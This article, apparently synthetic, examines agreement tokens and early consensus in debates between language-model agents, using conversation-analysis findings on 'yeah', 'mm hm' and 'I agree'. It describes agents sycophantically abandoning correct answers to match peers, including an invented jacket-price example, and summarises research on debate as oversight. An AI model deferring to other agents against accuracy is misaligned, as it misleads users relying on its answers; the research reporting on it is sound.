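# Agreement Tokens and Early Consensus in Discussions Between Language Models

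## How language models hold a discussion

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a large language model answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. Developers use it to get more accurate answers from models they already have, without new training data. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though its search ended in July of that year.

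The instances, which researchers call agents, tend to agree eventually. Later turns often open with an agreement token, a short expression such as "I agree" or "excellent point" that accepts or praises what the last speaker said. Within a few rounds, most of the agents give the same answer. That answer may be better than any they started with, or it may be wrong, and an agent that started with the right answer may have dropped it. In human conversation, such expressions also have uses other than agreeing, so a transcript full of "yes" and "good point" needs to be read with care.

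### One growing text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token here is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. ("Agreement token" is a separate term from the study of conversation, for an expression that may run to several words.) As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, software produces a reply by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again on the longer text.

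In a conversation, the software keeps a list of messages and labels each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. It then turns the list into a single string with markers between the parts. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". When the other party is a second model, the software adds that model's turn to the string, and the first model continues from there.

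An agent therefore carries little from one round to the next. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on an object, so if the player regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object. Similarly, in the second round of a debate, an agent has the text of its first answer, the text of the other agents' answers, and whatever tendency in the trained network produced its first answer.

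The same holds within a turn. Once a reply starts with "I agree", the model generates the rest as a continuation of those words. Developers use this by writing the first characters of a reply themselves, such as an opening brace, so that the model continues in the right data format. An opening can clearly affect the format of a reply, but it is harder to establish whether it affects the answer.

### The debate loop

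Du, Li and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure from which much later work starts in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, a paper they had first circulated in 2023. It runs like this:

1. The software puts the question to each agent separately. Each writes an answer with its reasoning, and no agent has any other's text yet.
2. The software copies the other agents' answers into a new message to each agent and asks for an updated response.
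3. Each agent writes a new answer. Its input now holds the question, its own earlier answer and the answers of the others.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. If the agents still differ at the end, the software takes the most common answer.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) still treats this as the standard protocol and writes step 3 as $x_i^{t+1} = U(q, x_i^t, X_{-i}^t)$. Agent *i*'s next response depends on the question *q*, its own last response and its peers' last responses. The basic loop has no other inputs, and no agent looks anything up between rounds, so any improvement has to come from reworking text the agents already have.

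Authors number the rounds differently, which matters when comparing results. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the independent first answers are round one, so a two-round debate contains one revision. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) count the first answers as round zero, so two rounds contain two revisions.

In step 2, Du and colleagues instruct each agent to use the others' opinion "as additional advice" and give an updated response. For a grade-school maths problem, they call the others' solutions "additional information" instead. Neither prompt includes an instruction to look for mistakes, and "advice" suggests something that one would normally take. Even so, debates lasted longer with the "additional advice" prompt than with the other prompt they compared, which told agents to base their update on the others' opinion. Wynn and colleagues kept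 "additional advice" but added an instruction to examine all the solutions. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), by contrast, an agent may change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning, and it keeps its answer if unsure.

In Du and colleagues' illustration of the loop, the other agents' answers appear under the label "User Input", where a chat model normally receives a person's request, so they may seem to come from a user.

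The main runs used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. Debating agents got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 75.0% for a vote among agents that didn't confer. Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and finished with the right one. For example, three agents asked for 8+14×15+20−3×26 first gave 236, −214 and 210, but after one exchange all three gave the correct answer, 160.

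One of their printed examples shows how agents express agreement. The agents had to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 correctly answered 595, while Agent 1 used trial and error and answered 225. After reading the other solution, Agent 1 corrected the number of rubies but got the number of emeralds wrong, and changed its answer to 560. A round later, it wrote that it agreed with "the second agent" and answered 595. By then, Agent 2 had also written that it agreed with "the second agent", which was itself.

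Later designs vary less than their number suggests. Motger and colleagues counted 151 distinct designs in their 141 studies. Every agent reads every other agent's messages in 72% of these designs, messages pass between agents word for word in 86%, and all the agents in a debate run on the same model in 82%. Timing varies more, with agents writing simultaneously in 47% of designs and taking turns in 42%, where later speakers receive the earlier ones' text before writing. Among the designs with a stated rule for reaching the final answer, 46% take a vote and 21% continue until the agents are unanimous or reach a cap on rounds. In one variant in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), each of three agents must mark its turn AGREE or DISAGREE, and the discussion ends once at least half of them, meaning two, agree.

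### Three settings that share a name

Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate, and results from quite different exchanges circulate under the one word.

The loop above is used for debate on questions with a right answer, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice exams. The agents are all on the same side. Researchers can check each answer in each round against a key and count how often discussion corrects a wrong answer and how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Wynn and colleagues note that some authors call this cooperative kind of debate "multi-agent deliberation", which would be the clearer name if more people used it.

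Open discussions of ideas or opinions have no answer key. When agents negotiate a political coalition, assess a piece of writing or draft a legal argument, researchers rely on weaker measures, often a score from another model. Some study only the language. *CORE* (2025) analyzes the words used by pairs of agents that alternated for ten turns, with the whole conversation fed back in each time. Agreement in such a discussion cannot be wrong in the way that the answer of 225 gems is wrong, but it can still come before any agent has raised the alternative that would have changed the outcome.

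In another kind of discussion, two debaters argue opposite sides before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game, in which a win for one side is a loss for the other. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The purpose is to supervise systems whose work the judge could not assess unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concerns the use of debate to help a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares the two kinds of judge on ten scientific and technological discoveries and reports the result stated in its title. Early consensus is hardly a concern in this game, because a debater that concedes loses. The danger is that the wrong side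 persuades the judge.

Discussions between language models fall into two settings, depending on whether the designer gave the agents opposite sides to defend. A judge can be present in either setting. About 38% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey include one, and its job may be only to combine the arguments or to declare that the agents have reached consensus. The convergence that needs explaining occurs when the agents were not given opposite sides.

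### An invented exchange

In the following invented exchange, three agents have to work out what a £50 jacket costs after a shop cuts the price by 20% and then raises the new price by 20%. The right answer is £48, because the cut brings the price to £40 and the 20% raise adds £8.

In the first round, agent A works this out and answers £48. Agents B and C both answer £50, with the explanation that the two percentages cancel. The software then shows each agent the other two answers. A's second turn begins "Good point from both of you. I agree that the changes cancel out", and ends with £50. B and C repeat their first answers. All three agents choose the wrong answer, £50, in the final vote.

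A's change of answer is a flip, which is any change in an agent's answer from one round to the next. It is also peer adoption, because A moved to an answer that another agent had given, and it is harmful because a wrong answer replaced a right one. In the treasure-chest debate, Agent 1's move from 225 to 560 was a flip without peer adoption, because no other agent had proposed 560. Its later move from 560 to 595 was beneficial peer adoption. Agent 1 expressed agreement in that turn in much the same words as A, so the wording does not distinguish the beneficial change from the harmful one.

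The invented exchange also ends in premature consensus, which is agreement reached before the participants examined the reasons or alternatives that could have changed the outcome. B and C never calculated 20% of £40. A had done so but did not bring it up again. If B or C had tried the calculation in a second round and found fault with it, the discussion might still have been poor, but the agreement would not have been premature.

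A majority vote takes the agents' most common answer, and a vote without discussion is the baseline that a debate has to beat. In the original exchange, the discussion did not change the result, since a vote after the first round would also have given £50. But it removed A's differing answer, which was the only sign of a mistake. If B had also started at £48, an immediate vote would have been right by two to one, and the same flip by A would have made the final vote wrong by two to one. Wynn and colleagues found that harmful flips are most frequent when no other agent shares the correct answer, as was the case for A originally, and become rarer as more peers agree with it.

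A had some reason to doubt its working, since two equally capable peers disagreed with it, and on another question they might have been right. The problem is that A changed its answer without finding an error in the sum.

This sort of failure is often called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering another party at the expense of accuracy or the task. Researchers have mainly used the word for cases where a model gives an answer that matches the user's beliefs instead of the correct one. Wynn and colleagues, among others, have asked whether models are also sycophantic toward other agents.

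### Why the agents converge

Du and colleagues remarked in passing that their agents were relatively "agreeable". They suspected that this came from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, part of which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The idea that models defer because training made them agreeable is now one of four main explanations of convergence.

A rival explanation is that the rules of the exchange may be enough to produce agreement, whatever the participants are like. These rules include who reads what, the prompts, the order and when the discussion stops. Other researchers hold that discussion only averages what the agents already believed, so it adds little to a count of their first answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026) makes a version of this point, that debate which merely mixes existing proposals has no guaranteed advantage over a vote. The most favourable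 view is that much of the convergence is justified revision, with agents changing their answers because they have met a better argument, as Agent 1 eventually did with the emeralds.

Researchers disagree on two further questions. The first is whether words of agreement steer a discussion or only reflect a change that has already happened. The second is whether maintaining disagreement, through prompts or the design of the discussion, leads to better answers. Explaining why agents change their answers or counting how often they do doesn't settle either question.

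## What "mm hm", "yeah" and "I agree" do in human conversation

Sociologists and linguists have studied words like "yeah" for decades using conversation analysis. They record ordinary talk, transcribe it with its pauses, overlaps and half-finished words, and work out what each turn does from what came before it and how the next speaker responds. The method doesn't depend on guessing what speakers privately thought, so it can also be used on text from language models. One of its basic findings is that listeners often say "mm hm" or "yeah" without agreeing to anything.

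### Passing up a turn

Whenever a speaker finishes a sentence, someone else could start talking, so a long story needs listeners who repeatedly pass up the chance. In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff argued that listeners do this with "uh huh", "mm hm" and nods, which he called continuers. A listener who uses a continuer treats the speaker as not yet finished and lets them go on.

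One of his examples comes from a radio phone-in. A caller who wants to ask the host something begins with the background: "I wrote a letter." The host says "mh hm". The caller adds that it went to the governor, and the host says "mh hm" again. The host says "yes" only after the caller asks whether a reply is likely. The "yes" answers that question, whereas the earlier responses only left the caller room to reach it.

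Listeners can use a continuer when the speaker has already finished. Another caller described a judge who was sick of contracts that give things in large print and take them away in small print, and who declared one void. The host said "mhhm" and waited, but the story was over, and the caller had to explain that it might help a woman who had phoned in earlier. The "mhhm" showed that the host thought the story was unfinished, so the caller could tell that the host had misunderstood.

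A continuer is much weaker evidence that the listener has understood the content. After almost anything a person says, a listener can ask "huh?", "who?" or "what?", which conversation analysts call initiating repair. When the listener says "uh huh" instead, the speaker infers that nothing needed repair. In another of Schegloff's extracts, a speaker says that a man is "going to make his own paintings", and the listener says "mm hmm". The speaker then corrects the mistake by saying "I mean his own frames", and the listener says "yeah". The listener had not questioned "paintings", and the transcript doesn't show whether they noticed the mistake.

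Schegloff used the same reasoning to explain why people hear "uh huh" as agreement. Someone who is about to disagree often starts by querying what they have just heard, so when no query comes, the speaker may conclude that the listener won't disagree. But a listener can pass up one chance to query and still object later. Schegloff called "uh huh" equivocal as a sign of understanding or agreement, and remarked that people who had relied on it would have "discovered and regretted" this.

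All this depends on people having to negotiate who speaks next. In the basic debate loop between models, the software assigns the turns, so an agent cannot pass up a turn and has little use for a continuer such as "mm hm".

### "Mm hm", "yeah", "no", "oh" and "okay"

As Grivičić and Nilep recount in *When Phonation Matters* (2004), the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson proposed in 1984 that a listener who says "mm hm" intends to keep listening, while one who says "yeah" is often about to take over as speaker. Jefferson recognised that many uses of "yeah" don't fit this pattern, and suggested that pronunciation might account for some of them.

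Grivičić and Nilep followed up that suggestion by studying about 25 minutes of phone calls in which men kept telemarketers talking for fun. In one call, a salesman tries to work out the surcharge on five calls at 35 cents each. The customer offers "a dollar fifty somethin'". "Yeah, it's like a dollar fifty five," says the salesman, and carries on with his pitch. The customer answers "yeah" in a creaky voice, the low rattle that often comes at the end of a sentence, and says nothing more. His "yeah" kept him in the listener's role, whereas the salesman had used the word to go on speaking. They had agreed on a wrong sum, since five times 35 cents is $1.75.

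In these calls, the speaker went on talking after 56 of the 93 ordinary "yeah"s, but after only one of the five creaky ones. Five cases are too few to establish what creaky voice does. The ordinary "yeah"s support Jefferson's proposal only as a tendency, since the speaker did not continue after 40% of them.

"No" can be a supportive reply when it follows a negative statement. In one example, a woman named Maggie had blacked out briefly at a wedding party. She told a colleague that her mother had asked whether she'd had too much to drink, and that she had said no. The colleague answered with a long, emphatic "No", which Jefferson heard as "I'm on your side".

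Harrie Mazeland suggested that "no" could also be a plain acknowledgement, equivalent to "mm hm" but fitted to a negative statement. In *Variations in Acknowledgement Choice*, Mazeland proposed that what such a word does depends partly on how its meaning relates to the utterance it answers. Jefferson (2002), in *Is "no" an acknowledgment token?*, tested the idea by collecting short responses to negative statements. In everyday talk, British speakers said "no" in 166 of 193 cases (86%) and Americans in 67 of 248 (27%). British doctors talking to patients said it in 37% of cases, and American doctors in none of 68.

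Matching a negative with a negative is therefore not a general rule of English. Jefferson concluded that British speakers routinely use "no" as a continuer, while Americans use it only to take someone's side. The figures for doctors are weaker evidence, because the samples were small and the British ones all came from a single clinic. Still, the difference between ordinary British and American speakers is large enough to cast doubt on any list that gives each agreement token a fixed meaning.

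Heritage (1984), in *A change-of-state token and aspects of its sequential placement*, proposed that speakers use "oh" to indicate a change in what they know or are aware of. In a British conversation, one man asks another how much time Norman gets off. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". His "oh" marks the moment he caught the question. A person who says "oh" has taken something in, but may still think it wrong. Heritage (2016) notes that "oh" can stand alone when it closes off a sequence, but earlier in a sequence it nearly always comes with other words.

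People often say "okay" to accept what was just said and move on to the next matter. Novick and Sutton counted 1,107 acknowledgements in 2,499 turns of phone calls for driving directions (*An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems*, 1994). In one call, the person giving directions asks for a starting point, gets it and says "Okay, one moment please" to close that question and begin the next step. "Okay" is also common at the end of a story, where a new speaker or topic often follows. It can therefore help close a subject even if no one has examined it.

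### Going along with a story and taking the teller's side

Stivers (2008), in *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, separated two kinds of support that listeners give. A listener who aligns accepts that a story is under way and that the teller has the floor until it ends. (This has nothing to do with AI alignment.) A listener can align without affiliating, that is, without endorsing the teller's attitude to the events, for example that the trip was a nuisance.

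Stivers studied about 40 stories told face to face in American English and 40 nods that listeners made during them without speaking. In one story, Nicole tells her colleague Shauna where she plans to go for her boyfriend's birthday and mentions that she has a gift certificate. Shauna says "mm hm". Nicole then adds that the certificate was for her own birthday, a detail that hardly advances the story, and looks at Shauna. Shauna nods, and Nicole continues. Stivers thinks the "mm hm" was enough to keep the story going, but Nicole wanted some sign that Shauna saw the plan as she did.

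The case isn't conclusive, because Nicole wasn't looking at Shauna during the "mm hm", and the look that followed may have prompted a nod. The contrast between nods and spoken continuers also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Outside raters of Finnish storytelling heard empathy mainly in the spoken continuers while a story was in progress, and nods had little effect. The distinction between aligning and affiliating is useful even if particular signals don't fit neatly into one category or the other.

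It also helps explain why "oh" can disappoint. In another of Stivers's recordings, Lianne explains that a choral fellowship would have required her to be in Los Angeles. Her friend Taryn replies "oh", which acknowledges the information but offers no view on whether Los Angeles is a problem. Lianne then begins to say outright that she doesn't want to be there, and Taryn nods.

Approval can also come too soon. In a phone call, Hyla is describing the plot of a play to Nancy, who interrupts to say it sounds "so good". Hyla tells her to wait and goes on to describe a character who is "a real bigot". Nancy's comment affiliates with Hyla by showing enthusiasm for the play, but it does not align with the telling, because it treats the description as complete when an important part is still to come.

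Praise also affects the timing of talk. In *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments* (1986), Charles Goodwin examines a conversation in which a listener says both "uh huh" and "oh wow" while someone else is speaking. As Novick and Sutton summarise his analysis, continuers such as "uh huh" tend to overlap with the speaker's talk and form a bridge to the next part. When the listener gives an assessment such as "oh wow", the speaker typically waits for the listener to finish before going on.

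A listener's response can change what a speaker says next. In a phone-in call that Schegloff studied, a caller acts out hailing a cab, including her shouts to the driver. The host says only "mm hm". She leaves the story and announces that she is waving her arm now, then adds "here in my living room" and laughs. This time the host laughs too, and she returns to the story. Schegloff interprets the performance as designed to get a reaction, with the caller adding to it until she got one. He also suggests that a listener who gives the same token four or five times in a row may hint at fading interest.

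One call can't establish how large or how common such effects are. Clark and Krych (2004) cite an experimental paper by Bavelas, Coates and Johnson among the evidence that speaking is something speakers and listeners do together. But people who respond to one another second by second, with laughter and nods, can influence a speaker in ways that aren't possible when each participant reads a finished message.

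### Claiming to understand and demonstrating it

People in conversation also have to establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, called this process grounding. A speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it. They can move on once both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People may need much more evidence when taking down a telephone number than when chatting.

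From a large collection of recorded British conversations, Clark and Schaefer distinguished five kinds of evidence, which they graded roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener continues to pay attention.
2. The listener starts on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer.
3. The listener acknowledges, by nodding or saying "uh huh" or "yeah".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for instance with a paraphrase.
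5. The listener repeats all or part of what the speaker said, word for word.

People don't acknowledge each other's acknowledgements forever because each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, when a caller gives a book's shelf number as "F six two", the other person repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other person ends the exchange with "thanks very much".

The order of the list is less convincing as a guide to who has understood what. It puts "uh huh" above a relevant answer, but an answer usually shows more of what the speaker understood. When one speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and the other says about a hundred miles, the reply shows that the second speaker took it as a question about distance. Word-for-word repetition, at the top of the list, proves only that someone heard the words, since a person can repeat a sentence perfectly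 without understanding it.

A more useful test is whether the reply could have exposed a misunderstanding. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a man asks who evaluates a property, and the other speaker answers that the building society's surveyor does. "No," says the man, "I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The answer revealed the misunderstanding, so the man could correct it. If the second speaker had been telling a story and received only a nod, a similar misunderstanding might have gone unnoticed.

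An acknowledgement can come just before the speaker reveals that they haven't understood. One of Novick and Sutton's callers hears that the route goes north on Speer Boulevard. The caller says "Okay," then asks, "I want to go right on Speer?" The person giving directions replies that it will be a left. If the caller had stopped at "okay", that person would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

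A negative reply can show understanding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She first checks that he said "have a car", and he says "yeah". She then answers "no", which gives Alan evidence that she has understood his question.

The same distinction applies to agreement. A person can claim to have reached the same conclusion by saying "I agree", or demonstrate it by working through the problem again and getting the same result. Reworking the problem demonstrates agreement because it could have given a different result. Agent A only claimed to agree when it said "I agree" about the price of the jacket.

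### Agreeing first and disagreeing afterwards

In most conversations, agreeing is easier than disagreeing. Conversation analysts describe this as preference, an idea that Harvey Sacks and Anita Pomerantz introduced. The term refers to how people build their replies, not to what they want. Laughter is the preferred response to a joke, and almost any other response treats the joke as unfunny. The preferred response to an invitation is acceptance. Someone can accept "Come to dinner Sunday" with a simple "okay", but someone who refuses will usually hesitate or give a reason, even if they are glad to have an excuse.

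Agreement with an opinion also generally comes at once and needs no explanation. Disagreement is usually a dispreferred response, which speakers delay, soften or explain. They may pause, say "well", and then partially concede before disagreeing. Some start with a question, which gives the other person a chance to amend the statement before anyone openly objects. In Stivers's recordings, one boy interrupts his mother's story about a basketball game to ask "his buddy?", and asks again with more stress when she keeps going. She then has to defend the word by explaining that the player's buddy was on his own team.

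Another common way to disagree is to begin with agreement. In a British conversation quoted in *Yeah, but how?* (Gibb-Reid and Diskin-Holdaway, 2025), Poppy says she dreamt that her kid had got a cabin bed. "Yeah but you haven't got a kid Poppy," her friend replies, laughing. In response, Poppy sighs and revises her account, saying she dreamt that she'd got a kid. The friend's turn begins with "yeah" but corrects Poppy, so classifying it by its first word would miss the objection.

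In *Investigating the role of 'yeah' in stance-dense conversation* (2015), Freeman, Levow and colleagues recorded 20 pairs of people who had to arrange goods in an imaginary superstore and cut an imaginary county budget. These tasks are closer to a discussion between models than storytelling is, since both partners have to settle on something. Annotators considered both the words and how people said them, and put 2,475 "yeah"s into the six most common categories. About 75% expressed agreement, and a little over 5% only showed that the person was listening. People also said "yeah" when offering an opinion (111), showing reluctance to accept an idea (57) or trying to convince their partner (48), and about half the cases in these three groups also counted as agreement.

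In this kind of task, "yeah" is decent evidence of agreement, but not of strong agreement. Of the agreeing "yeah"s that Freeman and colleagues analysed acoustically, annotators rated 93% as weak. A turn that opens with an agreeing word is more likely to express agreement, but the rest of it may contain a reservation, a counter-argument or a different proposal.

"I agree" is more explicit than "yeah", as nobody says it merely to show that they are listening, but it can still leave unclear what the speaker agrees with and why. The radio caller who had written to the governor began by telling the host "I agree with you so much", referring to everything the host had said. The caller picked out no particular point and gave no reason, then said "now" and asked to put a question to the host. The agreement may have been sincere, but it was also a polite way to introduce the caller's question.

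People can also show that they have their own grounds for agreeing. Hanlon, Nguyen and Terazawa (2014) describe one device from Pomerantz's work, the upgrade, in which a speaker agrees by giving a stronger evaluation. Suppose someone says that a film was terrible. A friend who replies "yes, it was" accepts the verdict. One who replies "it was dreadful, I walked out halfway through" agrees more strongly and also reveals that they saw the film. The second reply is more useful to anyone deciding whether to watch it, because it reports a separate experience. The stronger adjective alone would add little, since a person can say "dreadful" without having seen the film.

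### What a transcript leaves out

Most of these findings come from spoken English, often from a few dozen cases or fewer. Conversation analysts choose extracts to show how a practice works, so a clear example of "yeah, but" does not show how common it is. Traum notes that the style and frequency of acknowledgements vary widely with the medium. In the British recordings that Clark and Schaefer used, people followed an answer with an acknowledgement or similar response 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where they could not see each other nod.

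Speakers also say "yeah" differently depending on what they mean by it. Freeman and colleagues found that reluctant "yeah"s were louder and higher in pitch on average than every other type. "Yeah"s that expressed agreement, reluctance or simple listening had longer vowels than those that came with an opinion or an argument. Ordinary written transcripts don't record loudness, pitch or vowel length.

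Gibb-Reid and Diskin-Holdaway found that "yeah" is hard to classify from text alone. They took 102 examples from conversations recorded in Derby, England, and wrote a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a category. Gibb-Reid had access to the audio. A second coder, trained in linguistics, had only the transcript, with two turns of context on either side. The two coders at first agreed on 51% of the cases.

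The coders disagreed mostly about "yeah"s that Gibb-Reid had classified as signs of listening. There were 31 of these, and the other coder put none of them in that category and labelled 22 as agreement. In one case, a man looking through a book says "here's Costa Blanca". His companion says "yeah", a page turns, and the first man moves on to the temperatures. The companion may have been agreeing that this was Costa Blanca or just following along.

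The decision tree was part of the problem. An early question asked whether the "yeah" was part of an utterance offering an opinion, and the second coder could answer yes too easily. After the two coders discussed the cases and reworded the questions, they agreed on 95% of them. A new coder using the revised tree matched their answers 81% of the time, but another matched them only 56% of the time. Better instructions evidently help, but they don't make the judgement routine.

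The first result suggests that counting agreement tokens in written discussions, by hand or by program, can overstate agreement. The coder who worked only from the text counted many "yeah"s as agreement where the researcher with the audio heard only signs of listening. Text from a language model has no recording, so a reader has to judge an opening "yeah" or "good point" by what came before it and by the rest of the turn.

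## What agreement looks like in transcripts of model discussions

Agents in a text debate must each produce a full response in every round, so they cannot reply with only "mm hm". Instead, they acknowledge each other at the start of a substantive turn, for example by writing "Building on your point" and continuing for a paragraph or two.

This makes transcripts easier to read in one respect, since an opening such as "good point" never serves only to let the other speaker continue. But the same turn also contains the agent's own contribution, which may conflict with the acknowledgement.

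People do say continuers such as "uh huh" to voice agents. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied recordings of visitors talking to a Pepper robot in a museum in 2022 and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025. Most voice agents in wide use at the time treated a long enough pause after speech as a sign that the person had finished, and then generated a reply. OpenAI doesn't disclose the exact method behind ChatGPT's voice mode, but its developer documentation suggests that it works this way.

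By that rule, "uh huh" counts as a complete turn. If a person says it to encourage an agent halfway through an explanation, the agent stops and responds to it. The person was declining a turn, but the software treated the token as a bid to speak. Rudaz and colleagues found that people talked with this risk in mind, since anything they said near the agent could set off an unwanted reply. The error comes from the turn-taking software. Pepper, which didn't run on a language model, had the same weakness.

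### Deferential openings under a leader

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counted messages that opened with agreement in discussions that had no answer key. Groups of three agents discussed a field of machine learning for four rounds, and then one agent wrote a research proposal. Each type of group held 50 separate discussions of each of 20 fields. In the main runs, every agent used DeepSeek-V3, and the types of group differed in their prompts. In leader-led groups, a senior expert began each round by assigning each of two collaborators a part of the topic.

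The researchers compared the first sentence of each collaborator's turn with two lists. The deferential list included "Building on", "Excellent point", "I fully agree" and "Great insight", along with openings that paraphrased the last speaker before adding something. The pushback list included "I disagree", "however", "I'm not convinced" and "alternatively". Deferential openings appeared in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and pushback openings in fewer than 1%.

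In one session on neuroscience, the leader asked Collaborator 1 to explore uses of brain imaging and Collaborator 2 to cover limitations and ethics. Collaborator 2 began "Building on Collaborator 1's point about multimodal neuroimaging" and then cited another success rather than a limitation, saying that combining two imaging methods had also produced insights into decision-making. The leader thanked both collaborators, summarised their points and assigned the next tasks. The final proposal was to use brain imaging in treating disorders of memory and decision-making, and no agent had suggested a different direction.

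Chen and colleagues drew this example from sessions that met their definition of "polite consensus collapse", in which nobody objects, the collaborators raise no questions of their own, and the proposal recombines the leader's themes. The example illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

The 61% is a share of sessions, and each session contains several collaborator turns, so the share of turns that open deferentially may be lower. The researchers had also instructed collaborators to "build upon others' ideas", which is very close to the first phrase on their list of deferential phrases, so some of the agents were probably just following the prompt. The rates also cover only sessions with a leader. Without a rate for groups of peers, we can't tell whether having a leader made deferential openings more common.

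Counting first sentences misses objections that arrive in the second sentence, as in a longer version of "yeah, but", and agreement expressed without agreeing words. For example, in a session on reinforcement learning, a collaborator opened by saying that the interplay between two methods "presents a fascinating tension". That phrase is on neither list, but the turn stayed entirely within the leader's assignment. Still, a rate below 1% means that turns hardly ever opened with blunt disagreement.

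### What those discussions produced

To measure how varied the proposals were, Chen and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different ideas in a set. Software converts each of *n* proposals into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar each pair is and arranges the results in a matrix *K*. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right),$$

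where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. If all the proposals are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If the proposals have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is *n*. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more diverse, the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

The table gives the diversity score for each type of group, and ratings out of ten for overall quality and workability (how feasible the plan was).

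| Group | Agents' roles | Diversity | Quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led | Senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Vertical | Senior expert, mid-career researcher, PhD student | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Naive | Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary | Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

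The junior peers produced the most varied proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least varied. The experts' proposals were rated higher for quality, but only by about 0.6 of a point. DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the proposals, rated 60 from each type of group.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to authority and to the way the agents interact. The scores only partly fit that account, because the interdisciplinary group had no leader and came last, while the leader-led group came second despite its many deferential openings. The ranking also depends on how the scores are calculated. The scores in the table pool all 20 fields, so they include differences between fields. When the researchers averaged separate scores for each field, leader-led groups fell to 2.29, well below the PhD students at 2.76 and close to the interdisciplinary groups at 2.20. The naive groups'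 rank is unclear, because one within-field comparison gives them 3.09 and another implies about 1.66.

The interdisciplinary result may have a simpler cause. The same three specialists discussed every field, including learning theory and software infrastructure. "Clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their proposals' titles. A biologist and a doctor would tend to steer any topic toward biology and medicine, even if they disagreed throughout.

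Further experiments separated the effect of the agents' roles from that of the discussion's structure. When all the agents spoke as equals, senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89 within fields), so a senior title did not reduce variety by itself. Giving each interdisciplinary agent a different model raised that group's score from 2.20 to 2.94, although the mixed-model groups covered only five of the fields. With GPT-5.1 in all three roles, the score ranged from 1.66 to 2.82 depending on the discussion's structure. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents playing senior researchers, a first round in which agents wrote without reading one another led to less varied proposals (2.67) than a discussion in which everyone read everything (3.13).

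The researchers also examined whether the leader's collaborators were adding anything. For 400 leader-led and 400 horizontal sessions, they measured how far each turn was in meaning from the average of all earlier turns. Novelty per turn was 0.295 for the collaborators and 0.306 for the PhD students, a small difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The collaborators' turns were much closer to the session's opening message, with a similarity of 0.63 compared with 0.44 for the students.

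In the leader-led sessions, the collaborators often opened their turns with agreement, but they still added new material at about the usual rate and kept it close to the subject the leader had set. In conversation analysis, much of this counts as aligning, because they were going along with an activity in which one agent gives assignments and the others carry them out. It doesn't show that they would have endorsed the leader's view if asked to assess it.

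### Coders that acknowledge and still disagree

Discussions look different when agents start with different answers. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two copies of GPT-4o-mini did qualitative coding, which means labelling passages of text according to a set of definitions. The passages came from lessons, human rights cases, interviews about music, and medical abstracts. Each coder first decided alone whether a label applied. The two then discussed the passages they disagreed on for up to three rounds, and the software recorded a disagreement if they still differed after that.

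In many turns, a coder acknowledged another coder's view and then disagreed with it. In one discussion, the coders argued over whether the words "what about negative harmony" were a genuine question. Coder 1 wrote that it appreciated Coder 2's interpretation, then argued that the phrase was rhetorical. Coder 2 replied, "After considering Coder 1's arguments, I maintain" that it was a question. They continued politely, and neither changed its position.

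In another discussion, Coder 2 began "Upon reevaluating my position", explained why a passage was informative after all, and only wrote at the end of the turn that it agreed with Coder 1. This was peer adoption, but the turn opened almost the same way as the earlier one in which a coder kept its original position.

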